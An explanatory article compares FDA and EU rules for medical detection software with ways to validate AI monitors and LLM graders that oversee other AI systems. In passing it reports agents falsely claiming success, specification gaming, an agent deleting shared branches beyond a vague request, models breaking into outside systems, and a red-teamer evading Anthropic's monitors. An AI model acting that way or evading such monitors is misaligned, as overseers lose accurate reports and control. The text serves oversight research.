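# Validating AI Systems That Monitor or Grade Other AI Systems: Lessons from the Regulation of Medical Detection Software

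## Detection software, AI monitors and the measures used to judge them

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to monitor or grade other AI systems. A monitor reads another system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags or blocks what looks harmful or unauthorised. A grader scores another system's answers or conduct, for an evaluation or as a training signal. Most monitors and graders are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and researchers often call a grader an LLM judge. Few rules set a minimum accuracy that either must reach before a company relies on it.

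Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for longer. Since 1998, device regulators have judged software that marks possible disease on medical scans. The software can miss disease or raise false alarms, and clinicians can trust it too much or too little. Researchers have studied it in laboratory tests, experiments with radiologists, everyday screening and randomized trials, and their results can help decide what to require of an AI monitor.

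### Software that marks a mammogram

Computer-aided detection or diagnosis (CAD) software helps clinicians find or judge abnormalities in medical images. One of its main uses is breast screening. A woman without symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist looks for signs of cancer such as a mass or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. The CAD program analyses the same digital image and marks any area that resembles one of these signs. The radiologist judges whether any marked area is concerning, then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

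A clinician, not the program, decides whether to recall a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, describes this software in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) as a device that directs the clinician's attention and does not replace a qualified radiologist's review.

The marks can appear while the radiologist first reads the image (concurrent reading) or only after a complete unaided reading (second reading). FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists this timing among the factors that may change how well clinicians perform with the software, along with the size, shape and number of the marks and what the clinician knows about the abnormalities the software looks for. The same program may therefore help when used in one way but not in another.

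### A monitored agent and a graded answer

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. The record of these actions is called a transcript, or trajectory. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that the AI company Anthropic built for its coding agent, and includes an example. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

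A monitor that reads this transcript has to recognise that the command is destructive and judge whether such a vague request authorised it. Judging authorisation is harder. In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the monitor recognised the danger but read something the user said as broader consent than it was.

A monitor can be as simple as a general-purpose LLM with a written instruction. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), the monitor receives the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results, and returns a suspicion score from 1 to 10. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for monitors, the monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict, and in one version it must also quote the transcript as evidence. Designers also differ on how much of the transcript to show the monitor. Anthropic's coding monitor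 receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

A grader works in much the same way. It reads a question, an answer and marking instructions, and returns a score. Petri, an open-source toolkit that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses this method to grade behaviour. An "auditor" model runs the tested model through simulated situations, and a "judge" model then rates each transcript for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, on Anthropic's scales from 0.0 to 1.0.

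### What happens after a flag or a score

Monitors differ in what follows from their output, and this determines what an error costs.

Some monitors block actions without waiting for a person to decide. Auto mode, Anthropic's coding monitor, checks risky commands before they run and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The agent then tries another approach, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session the system asks the user. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, but a miss lets a dangerous command run without anyone reviewing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company made this monitor the default on several paid plans after an experiment in which it blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another monitor, which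 detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Other monitors flag cases for a person to review, usually after the event. In its alignment risk update of April 2026, Anthropic described monitors of this kind that scan transcripts of its staff's AI use and flag around 1% of what they scan. A further automated stage discards most of those flags, and researchers examine roughly 50 trajectories a week. In this setup, a false alarm takes up researchers' limited time, and a correct flag comes too late to prevent the action, though it may help staff undo the damage or prevent a repeat.

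A grader's scores often inform a decision about a whole model. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's release documents cite scores from automated audits, and Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on that basis. A grader that is consistently too lenient could make a risky model look safe to the people who decide on its release. If the score is used to train the model, the model may learn whatever the grader mistakenly rewards.

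FDA sorts CAD software by function too, with a separate regulation for each type. CADe software marks suspicious places, CADx software characterises a finding, and CADt software moves urgent cases up the queue. When a commenter asked about one program that quantifies disease risk and another that suggests the sequence in which to read cases, FDA replied that they were probably CADx and CADt, and so fell outside its order on CADe.

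| CAD type | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| CADe | A monitor that points to suspicious steps in a transcript that a person is reading | A radiologist reads every mammogram; people read very few transcripts |
| CADx | A grader that rates one answer or transcript | Developers often combine many scores into one result, and nobody reviews each case |
| CADt | A monitor that selects transcripts for human review | The rest of the radiologist's queue still gets a reading; an unflagged transcript usually does not |
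| None of the three | A monitor that blocks an action by itself | CAD software leaves the decision to a clinician |

An AI agent, or a person directing one, can try to get past a monitor, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance in response to detection software. The table leaves out this difference, which affects every row. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitors. Anthropic reports that the current version of one monitor flagged every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, but almost none of the attacks that used the staff member's best strategy.

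A model can evade a monitor without intending to. In September 2026 Anthropic tested new monitors on transcripts of real incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

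To measure accuracy, testers run a monitor on cases whose true status they know. Each case then falls into one of four groups:

| | Truly bad | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged.

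- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − sensitivity
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- False alarm rate = FP / (TN + FP) = 1 − specificity

Machine learning papers often call sensitivity "recall". The overall share of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for sensitivity when bad cases are rare. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Agreement with human raters, the usual measure for graders, has a related weakness. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges in commercial use, points out that agreement shows whether a judge ranks answers as people do, but not which faults it misses.

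There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Auto mode has a fast first stage, set to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic found that the fast stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real commands and a miss rate of 6.6% on 52 real dangerous ones. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The miss rate is less certain than the false alarm rate because, with only 52 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

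When a monitor returns a score, its operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

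A monitor can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice. Suppose a monitor catches nothing until its false alarm rate reaches 1%, and catches everything from there on. Its AUC is 0.99, but it would not help an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless transcripts. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* gives special weight to the part of the curve with few false alarms, because too many would overwhelm human reviewers. Its monitors did better in that region with the 10-point score than with a yes-or-no verdict. However, statistics for that region are noisy when the test set is small.

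### Why most flags can be wrong

Someone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the predictive value: the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, or TP / (TP + FP). Machine learning papers call it "precision". It depends on how common bad cases are (the prevalence) as well as on the monitor:

Predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

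If 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, a million transcripts would contain 100 bad ones. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 90 of them, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags would be correct.

The same two rates give very different results in settings where positive cases are more or less common. Screening mammography finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, whereas exactly half of the 3,010 cases in Yang and colleagues' test set are bad, because each bad case is paired with a harmless one.

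| Setting | Bad cases per million | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare misbehaviour (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Breast screening (5 in 1,000) | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Balanced test set (1 in 2) | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Radiologists fall short of 99% specificity, with about 89% in a large US sample from 2007 to 2013. They recalled roughly 116 women per 1,000 examinations to find about 5 cancers, so about 4% of recalls found a cancer. Screening programmes accept that ratio because further tests can establish whether a recalled woman has cancer. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor in the example could raise only 90 false alarms per million transcripts, or about one for every 11,000 harmless transcripts, which is a specificity of about 99.99%.

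A modest detector can do well when the fault is common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) concerns agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. When its detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, it caught 72% of these false successes, and half of the flagged transcripts were false successes. These figures imply that about 7% of all transcripts were false successes. The paper still recommends using the detector to sort cases before human review, not to act alone.

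Serious misconduct can be far rarer than 1 in 10,000. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Most of these were not errors in the usual sense, because the scan was not looking for wrongdoing, but there were too many for any team of people to read. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as severe.

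### From accuracy to safety

These measures describe a monitor's verdicts on the cases it reads. Preventing harm also depends on several other steps, the first of which is reading the case at all. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's internal monitors covered 25% of consequential actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's later report, lists the same shares. A monitor with 90% sensitivity that reads a random 0.2% of traffic catches fewer than 2 in every 1,000 isolated bad actions in that traffic, unless something else draws attention to them.

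A filter or a person can also discard a correct flag before anyone acts on it. The filter behind that monitor discards 95% of its flags. When Anthropic slipped five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's traffic, four came through, an encouraging result from a very small test. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, when one's own judgment would have been better. A radiologist may look less closely at a part of the breast that the software has not marked, and an engineer may stop checking an agent that has a monitor.

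*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies publish. Its recommendations include that the companies report how many staged attacks reach a human reviewer and how many of those the reviewer escalates. Both requests stem from a question that regulators of CAD software have faced since the 1990s, namely whether good accuracy in a test shows that the monitored system is safer in use.

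## What medical device regulators ask for before clearance

At a public workshop in January 1996, an official announced that FDA was starting to write guidance on computer-aided diagnosis (FDA, 1996). FDA published the final guidance sixteen years later. In the meantime it approved several products, and its advisers argued over how much a manufacturer must show about the software's users as well as the software itself.

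### Device classes and the first approval

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need. General controls, such as rules on manufacturing quality, apply to every class and are enough for class I. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements that FDA sets for a particular type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the individual product is safe and effective. Any type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, however small its risk. Detection software for mammograms therefore started in class III.

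The lighter route to market is 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A device with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route, in which FDA places the new type directly in class I or II. Later devices of that type can use the first one as their predicate.

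FDA approved the first mammography CAD program, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, on 26 June 1998. Its advisory panel had backed the device unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. The company's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and FDA (1998) announced that radiologists detected almost 88 of 100 cancers with the program, compared with about 80 without it. The agency estimated that radiologists missed 20 cancers for every 80 they found in routine screening. They overlooked about half of the missed cancers, and the rest had visible signs that looked benign. A mark on the image mainly helps with the overlooked cancers, about 10 in every 100, so eight extra detections would be most of what the program could be expected to recover. The announcement gave no figure for false alarms.

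Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram unaided first, then switch on ImageChecker and look again at the places it marked. This order mattered for safety. FDA's approval summary for Second Look, another mammography program, states that the software does not increase the potential for missed lesions when radiologists use it as labelled. That holds if the unaided reading is as careful as it would have been without the program, but it may not if the radiologist skims the image and relies on the software to find lesions.

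### The advisory panels of 2008 and 2009

AuntMinnie's *CAD vendors hope FDA hearings will clear approval bottleneck* describes a backlog of applications that had been growing since 2007. On 4 and 5 March 2008, FDA convened its Radiological Devices Panel, a committee of outside experts, and first asked it what role standalone tests should play. Medical Device Daily reported that the acting chairman, the radiologist Leonard Glassman, summed up the panel's view by calling these tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a new CAD system. He thought a standalone test was probably enough for minor changes to existing software, but would not specify when a change stops being minor.

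The panel also recommended that manufacturers test mammography software for both concurrent and second reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*. Thomas Gwise, an FDA statistician, told the meeting that a randomized trial would establish whether a program improved sensitivity and specificity, but would take a long time and require very many patients. Most of the argument since then has been about which less demanding evidence can replace such a trial.

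FDA published two draft guidance documents in October 2009 (FDA, 2009), and the panel was less strict when it met again in November. An FDA reviewer reminded members of their earlier conclusion that reader studies should be the primary analysis. Glassman, who had chaired that earlier meeting, joked that its chairman "should be executed" for the remark (Medical Device Daily, 2009). The panel came close to agreeing that a manufacturer needs a clinical study if its new software finds fewer true abnormalities than the predicate. It was less sure whether software that raises more false alarms needs one. Some members feared that extra marks would distract readers from real findings, and the panel left FDA to decide how many were too many.

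Industry pressed for fewer studies. Stephen Vastagh of the Medical Imaging Technology Alliance, a trade association, told the panel that FDA had cleared or approved no new CAD product since October 2006, although companies had filed an estimated 10 to 20 applications. He blamed a few FDA staff, alleging that they wanted clinical studies for nearly every submission. Vastagh spoke for an interested party, but his account shows how a stricter standard can delay new products.

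Maryellen Giger of the University of Chicago instead proposed an independent institute to protect the integrity of test sets, and a minimum standard for sensitivity and false positives that every program would have to meet on its own. FDA's later rules for CAD software do not include either proposal.

### From guidance to class II

FDA (2012) announced the final versions of both guidance documents on 3 July 2012. One covers the documentation and testing in a 510(k) submission, and the other covers the design of clinical performance studies. AuntMinnie's *FDA releases final guidance documents on CAD* reported that FDA had revised the drafts to clarify, among other things, how manufacturers may reuse test data and when they may need a clinical study. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may choose another approach if it satisfies the law.

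Software that looks for lung nodules or colon polyps on CT scans was already in class II, while software for mammograms stayed in class III. In 2009, Glassman called the difference "regulatory and artificial." After reviewing its class III devices, FDA proposed in the Federal Register (2018) to move detection software for mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays to class II. It had approved 11 such devices since 1998 and believed it knew enough to write special controls.

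FDA issued the final order in January 2020, and it took effect the following month. The agency had received only two comments. In one, the commenter asked for three more controls: data from clinical use where necessary, periodic retraining of clinicians, and a quality assurance process for each device. FDA declined all three, partly because it had seen no sign of trouble in nearly 20 years. It also said it had required no post-approval studies in that time. That seems to conflict with beudamed's *P970058 S003*, a copy of an FDA approval record, which lists the agency's acceptance of a post-approval study protocol for ImageChecker in February 1999.

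Other types of CAD software had reached class II sooner. FDA put diagnosis software for breast imaging in class II in July 2017, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*. Triage software followed in February 2018, after Viz.ai made a De Novo request for its program ContaCT. Software that combines detection and diagnosis has been in class II since May 2018, although FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* added that classification to the regulations only in June 2025.

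In September 2022 FDA reissued both guidance documents with minor updates to match a change in its classification rules. In December 2025 FDA (2025) invited comments on a petition for a conditional, partial exemption from 510(k). The exemption would apply only to manufacturers that already hold a clearance for the same kind of radiology CAD software.

### What the rule for detection software requires

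The special controls for the reclassified software are in section 892.2070 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text is on eCFR, the government's online edition. The controls have two parts, one on testing and one on labelling.

The manufacturer must first describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, major components and limitations. It must also describe its test methods and datasets, which it must specify in advance so that it cannot run several analyses and report whichever looks best. The tests assess whether the software will improve the performance of readers (the clinicians who interpret the images) and how the software performs alone.

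The central requirement is that the results show readers perform better with the program when they use it as instructed for the intended patients. A program could mark 95% of cancers and still fail this requirement if readers already find those cancers without it, or if it makes so many false marks that readers dismiss the useful ones.

A good overall result can hide poor performance in an important subgroup, such as patients with another disease or images from a particular kind of scanner. The test set must therefore contain enough cases from each of these subgroups for the manufacturer to estimate performance and give a confidence interval, a range of plausible values. Under FDA's guidance, a subgroup result need not be statistically significant unless the manufacturer makes a claim about that subgroup.

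The label must state the intended patients and users, the training users need, the reading protocol and the compatible imaging equipment. It must also warn of situations, such as poor image quality, in which the software may fail or perform worse than expected, and summarise the test results, including those for subgroups. Buyers can therefore see how the manufacturer tested the product and where it is weak.

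The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The manufacturer proposes its own criteria for success, and FDA reviews them. An equivalent rule for monitors of AI agents would require a stated intended use, a test set in advance and published results, but no single pass mark for every monitor. This would let the criteria vary with the harm an error could cause, but the outcome would depend on a reviewer who can tell a demanding test from an easy one.

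### Five risks and the control for each

The 2018 proposal lists five risks to health and matches each with one or both parts of the special controls.

| Risk | Possible result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Unnecessary imaging or biopsy; wrong treatment | Tests showing that readers improve; labelling with detailed instructions and expected performance |
| False negative | Wrong diagnosis; delayed treatment | The same tests and labelling |
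| Use on the wrong patients or on incompatible images | Lower performance | Labelling that names the intended patients, compatible equipment and known failure conditions |
| Failure to follow the reading protocol | Lower sensitivity | Labelling that describes the protocol and user training |
| Device failure | Missing, late or incorrect output | Labelling with operating instructions and known failure conditions; design testing |

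For device failure, FDA's own table lists only labelling, but the text of the Federal Register notice adds design verification and validation testing.

FDA relies on test results to address the first two risks and on labelling alone to address both kinds of misuse. Yet misuse depends on what clinicians do under time pressure, and a manufacturer need not show that its label changes their behaviour. The reader tests do not show this either, because they measure improvement among people who follow the instructions. The list does not name automation bias separately, although the fourth risk would cover a radiologist who relies on the software and skips the full reading. An AI company would face the same problem if it validated a monitor on the assumption that engineers also check the agent's work, and the engineers then stopped checking.

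### When a manufacturer can skip the reader study

Under section 892.2070, the American rule for detection software, performance testing consists of one or more standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable". People often wrongly summarise the rule as requiring both a standalone test and a reader study. The 2018 proposal may have contributed to the confusion, since its summary of the controls lists standalone results and proof of reader improvement together, as if every submission needed separate tests for each.

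Manufacturers must still show that readers improve with the device, but they can sometimes meet this requirement by comparing it with an earlier device. FDA explained in the proposal that when two devices have the same intended use but different technology, it may be enough to run both on the same representative dataset and assess them the same way.

FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) gives the conditions in more detail. Formally it covers only the detection software that was already in class II, such as programs for CT scans, but the companion guidance on clinical studies, which does cover mammography, refers manufacturers to it on this question. FDA recommends a standalone test in every submission. The manufacturer may not need a reader study if it compares the new software directly with the predicate and finds at least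 one of these improvements:

- higher sensitivity, with a false positive rate that is no worse
- fewer false positives, with sensitivity that is no worse
- a better curve of sensitivity against the average number of false marks per case, taken over all thresholds.

The new software must also put its marks, both correct and false, in much the same places as the old software. Two programs with the same sensitivity and false positive rate can mark different structures, and readers may respond differently to those marks.

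Suppose an earlier program marks 85 of 100 known cancers and leaves an average of two false marks per case. A new version that marks 88, with the same number of false marks and in similar places, could go ahead without a reader study. If the new version marks 90 but leaves three false marks per case, its maker would have to show a better curve overall or test the program with readers.

This mostly helps a company updating its own product, because it can run the old version. A competitor may have no access to the predicate, and comparing figures from two separate studies is a poor substitute because the cases, scoring and reference standard may all differ. FDA also recommends a reader study when the new program scores worse than its predicate, when it works on a new kind of image, or when changes to the algorithm or the marks raise clinical concerns.

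The reasoning behind the exemption is that if the old program helped readers, and the new one is at least as accurate and marks similar places, the new one should help them too. This is sensible for a small update but becomes weaker over a long series of updates, because the original readers may have had different training, worked with different images or had more to gain from help. It also depends on someone having done the first reader study well. Most AI monitors have no such study to build on, so a company could not yet use this kind of exemption to show that its monitor helps human reviewers.

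### Triage, diagnosis and combined software

FDA asks for different evidence where the software has a different job.

| Type and section | What the software does | What the tests must show | Standalone results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADe, 892.2070 | Marks suspicious places | Readers improve | As applicable |
| CADx, 892.2060 | Characterises a lesion | Readers improve | Required |
| CADt, 892.2080 | Alerts clinicians to urgent images | Triage is effective, for example through faster review | Required |
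| Combined, 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterises abnormalities | Readers detect or diagnose better | Required, including accuracy of location |

eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers diagnosis software, which informs a judgment about a lesion. Triage software changes only the order or speed of review, so its maker need not show that radiologists become more accurate. The maker could instead show that specialists open urgent scans sooner. But a gain in speed doesn't show how often the software fails to flag urgent cases, which may then wait longer than before. The standalone results on the label give readers some idea of how often the software misses these cases.

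FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) identifies two risks specific to sorting. An alert about one patient can push other patients' images down the queue, and a clinician may treat the alert as a diagnosis, which the software was not tested to give. FDA matched every risk for triage software, including misuse, with both testing and labelling, which it did not do for detection software.

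The triage rule also forbids the software from removing any case from the queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. FDA's 2022 guidance on 510(k) submissions does not cover programs that declare some scans normal so that no clinician reads them, and FDA advises the makers of such programs to contact the agency. Many AI monitors resemble these programs, because a transcript they do not flag usually goes unread. Evidence of faster review would not be enough for these monitors, because their operators would also need to know what problems the monitors miss in the unread transcripts.

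The rule for combined software comes closest to the popular summary. It also contains the phrase "as applicable", but separate paragraphs require standalone results and proof that readers do better with the software. It is also more specific about the readers and cases used in testing. The readers must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. The test set must represent typical patients, and the manufacturer may enrich it only to obtain enough cases from important subgroups.

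### The European approach

The European Union has no rule specific to CAD software and regulates it under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021 and sets general requirements for all devices. For most devices above the lowest class, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) checks the manufacturer's evidence. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

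In March 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of representatives of the EU member states, published MDCG 2020-1, guidance on clinical evidence for medical software. Under this guidance, manufacturers should show three things. The first is valid clinical association, which means that the software's output has an established link to the disease. For a mammography program that marks clusters of calcium deposits, the manufacturer would show that such clusters are associated with cancer. The second is technical performance, which means that the program reliably and precisely produces that output from the images it receives. The third is clinical performance, which means that the output is clinically relevant when people use the software for its intended purpose. Accepted measures of clinical performance include sensitivity, specificity and predictive value.

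FDA's rule for detection software has no separate step for clinical association, the link between what the software detects and the patient's condition. A similar step would be useful for AI monitors, because the link between what they detect and harmful acts is often less certain than in radiology. A monitor that looks for statements of harmful intent in a model's written reasoning may detect them perfectly and still miss harmful acts, as happened when Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the systems it was attacking were simulated.

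The European guidance is less definite than the American rule about testing with human readers. It does not prescribe a reader study, and what a manufacturer has to show depends on the purpose and benefit it claims. A manufacturer can rely on clinical data from an equivalent device only if it has sufficient access to that device's data. The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to plan to keep collecting clinical data once its device is in use, or justify not doing so, whereas FDA decided in 2020 not to make such data a standard requirement for detection software.

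## Tests of the monitor on its own

FDA recommends a standalone test, without a clinician, for all detection software. The manufacturer runs the program on cases whose true status it knows and counts correct marks, misses and false alarms. Developers of AI monitors run similar tests, which provide most of the public evidence about monitors. The results depend heavily on which cases the testers choose and on who decides which cases are bad.

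### Building the test

The manufacturer starts from the intended use, which determines what counts as an error. Under FDA's guidance on 510(k) submissions, a mark on a benign lump is correct if the software is meant to find every abnormality, but it may be a false alarm if the purpose is narrower. The developer of a monitor also has to define its intended use. If a coding agent deletes a shared branch without permission, but nobody needed the branch, a monitor for unauthorised actions should flag the deletion, while a monitor for harmful actions need not.

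The manufacturer then collects cases. FDA accepts consecutive cases, meaning every patient at a site who meets written criteria, which prevents anyone from leaving out difficult cases. Because disease is rare in screening, FDA also allows enrichment, which means including a higher proportion of diseased or difficult cases than occurs in practice. It suggests reporting results for both an enriched set and a consecutive set, since the consecutive set may better represent performance in the clinic.

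However, manufacturers should not choose cases by how the device performed on them. Dropping the cancers a program missed would inflate its measured sensitivity. Adding only cancers it missed would make the program look worse than it is, and worse than a rival that fails on different cases. AI developers can make this mistake by accident if they build a test set from incidents that an earlier version of the monitor flagged, because the new version will probably catch most of them too.

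Test cases must also be separate from the data used to develop the software. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a detector of false claims of success had an AUC of 0.83 when no task appeared in both the training and the test data. A similar detector had an AUC of 0.93 in another check, which apparently used a random split that let the same task appear in both.

Testers then need a rule for what counts as a hit. For CAD software, the centre of the mark might have to fall inside the lesion, or the mark and the lesion might have to overlap by a certain proportion. A looser rule gives a higher sensitivity, so FDA wants the manufacturer to fix the rule beforehand and recommends reporting results under several versions of it. For an AI monitor, testers must decide whether a flag on a 200-step transcript counts if it points to the wrong step or comes after the damage. *Online Safety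 Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports the delay separately, as the average share of its steps that a model completes before a correct alarm.

Testers also have to fix the threshold before the test. If they try many thresholds on the test cases and report the best result, it will be better than the monitor can achieve on new cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* avoids this by choosing the threshold on a separate calibration set, where it limits the false alarm rate to a level the operator can accept. If users can change the threshold of a CAD program, FDA asks for sensitivity and false positives at each setting.

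Finally, the manufacturer reports a confidence interval for every measure, overall and for each important subgroup. For a monitor, useful subgroups would include the type of misconduct, the length of the transcript and the model behind the agent. A developer that makes several claims also has to plan a statistical correction for testing them all. If it tests twenty false claims at the usual 5% level, it should expect about one to pass by luck.

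### Who decides which cases are bad

The reference standard for a CAD test can be a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later examination, the output of another device or the opinion of expert clinicians. FDA asks manufacturers to explain their choice and set the method before the test begins. If the standard is expert opinion, the manufacturer should report the number of experts, their qualifications, their instructions, what patient information they saw and how the manufacturer combined their opinions. In its guidance on clinical studies, FDA adds that these experts should not also be readers in the study of the device.

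Experts often disagree, and the results should reflect their disagreement. One way to do this is to recalculate the software's accuracy many times, each time with a different random sample of the panel. If the accuracy changes a lot, it depends on who happened to be on the panel.

AI monitors have no equivalent of a biopsy for most kinds of misconduct, but some facts can be checked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* used tasks in which the agent recorded success or failure in a database and automated tests checked whether it had done the work. A recorded success was false if the tests failed, so no one had to judge the transcript. For customer service tasks, the paper used simple text patterns to separate false claims from honest admissions of failure. A human check of 200 cases agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time and with GPT-5's labels 83.5% of the time, so an LLM would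 have been a less accurate reference standard here.

Testers need human judgment to decide whether a user's vague request authorised a deletion, or whether a model meant to deceive, because no database holds the answer. FDA's rules on panels would apply with little change. An LLM can help label a large set, but it may make the same mistakes as the monitor under test if the two are similar. Their agreement would then make the monitor look more accurate than it is.

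### Reusing test cases

FDA discourages manufacturers from testing successive versions of a program on the same cases. Developers who see the results will tend, deliberately or not, to adjust the program until it does well on those cases. A manufacturer that still wants to reuse data should show that this does not unreasonably bias the results, and FDA recommends these controls:

- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time
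- retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods
- set a small, fixed limit on how many times a case can be used
- keep a firewall, so that algorithm developers see only summary results
- log every access, with the person, the test conditions and the results.

The log should include tests the manufacturer never reported. FDA also wants separate results for reused and new cases, because a program that does much better on the reused cases has probably become tuned to them.

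These controls would be useful for AI monitors, whose developers can change an instruction and rerun a test in minutes. Anthropic tuned the first stage of auto mode, its coding monitor, on its set of real dangerous commands. It also used that set to compare designs that showed the monitor different parts of the transcript. The 17% miss rate for the finished monitor comes from the same set, so the rate on new commands may be higher. Cases from a public benchmark may also end up in a model's training data. Retiring old cases matters here too, because last year's agent transcripts may look little like the work of current agents.

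### Sources of bias in a test set

FDA's guidance on clinical studies lists several sources of bias in estimates of accuracy, four of which apply directly to standalone tests.

Selection bias arises when the test cases do not represent the population on which the software will be used. If a company collects mammograms only from specialist cancer centres, its results may not hold in ordinary screening clinics. The commands used to measure auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4% all came from Anthropic's own employees. They may give clearer instructions than other users, or attempt riskier work, so the rate for other users could be higher or lower.

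Spectrum bias is a form of selection bias in which whole kinds of cases are missing. A set of mammograms with large masses but no small ones would make a CAD program look better than it is. Yang and colleagues risked a similar bias in AutoMonitor-Bench. They kept an example of specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, only if two experts agreed on it. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the disputed cases, which are probably the hardest for a monitor.

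Verification bias arises when testers know the true status of only some cases and leave out the rest. A CAD test that includes only women who had a biopsy will contain few of the cancers that nobody suspected. Anthropic's 52 real dangerous commands came from sessions in which an employee refused the command or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes commands that nobody noticed. If the monitor also tends to overlook such commands, its true miss rate is above 17%.

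The problem is worse when people review only the transcripts the monitor flags, because they learn how many flags are correct but not how many bad transcripts the monitor missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help, but only if misconduct is fairly common. In the earlier example with 100 bad transcripts in a million, a monitor that caught 90 would leave 10 among about 990,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these would find 0.1 bad transcripts on average.

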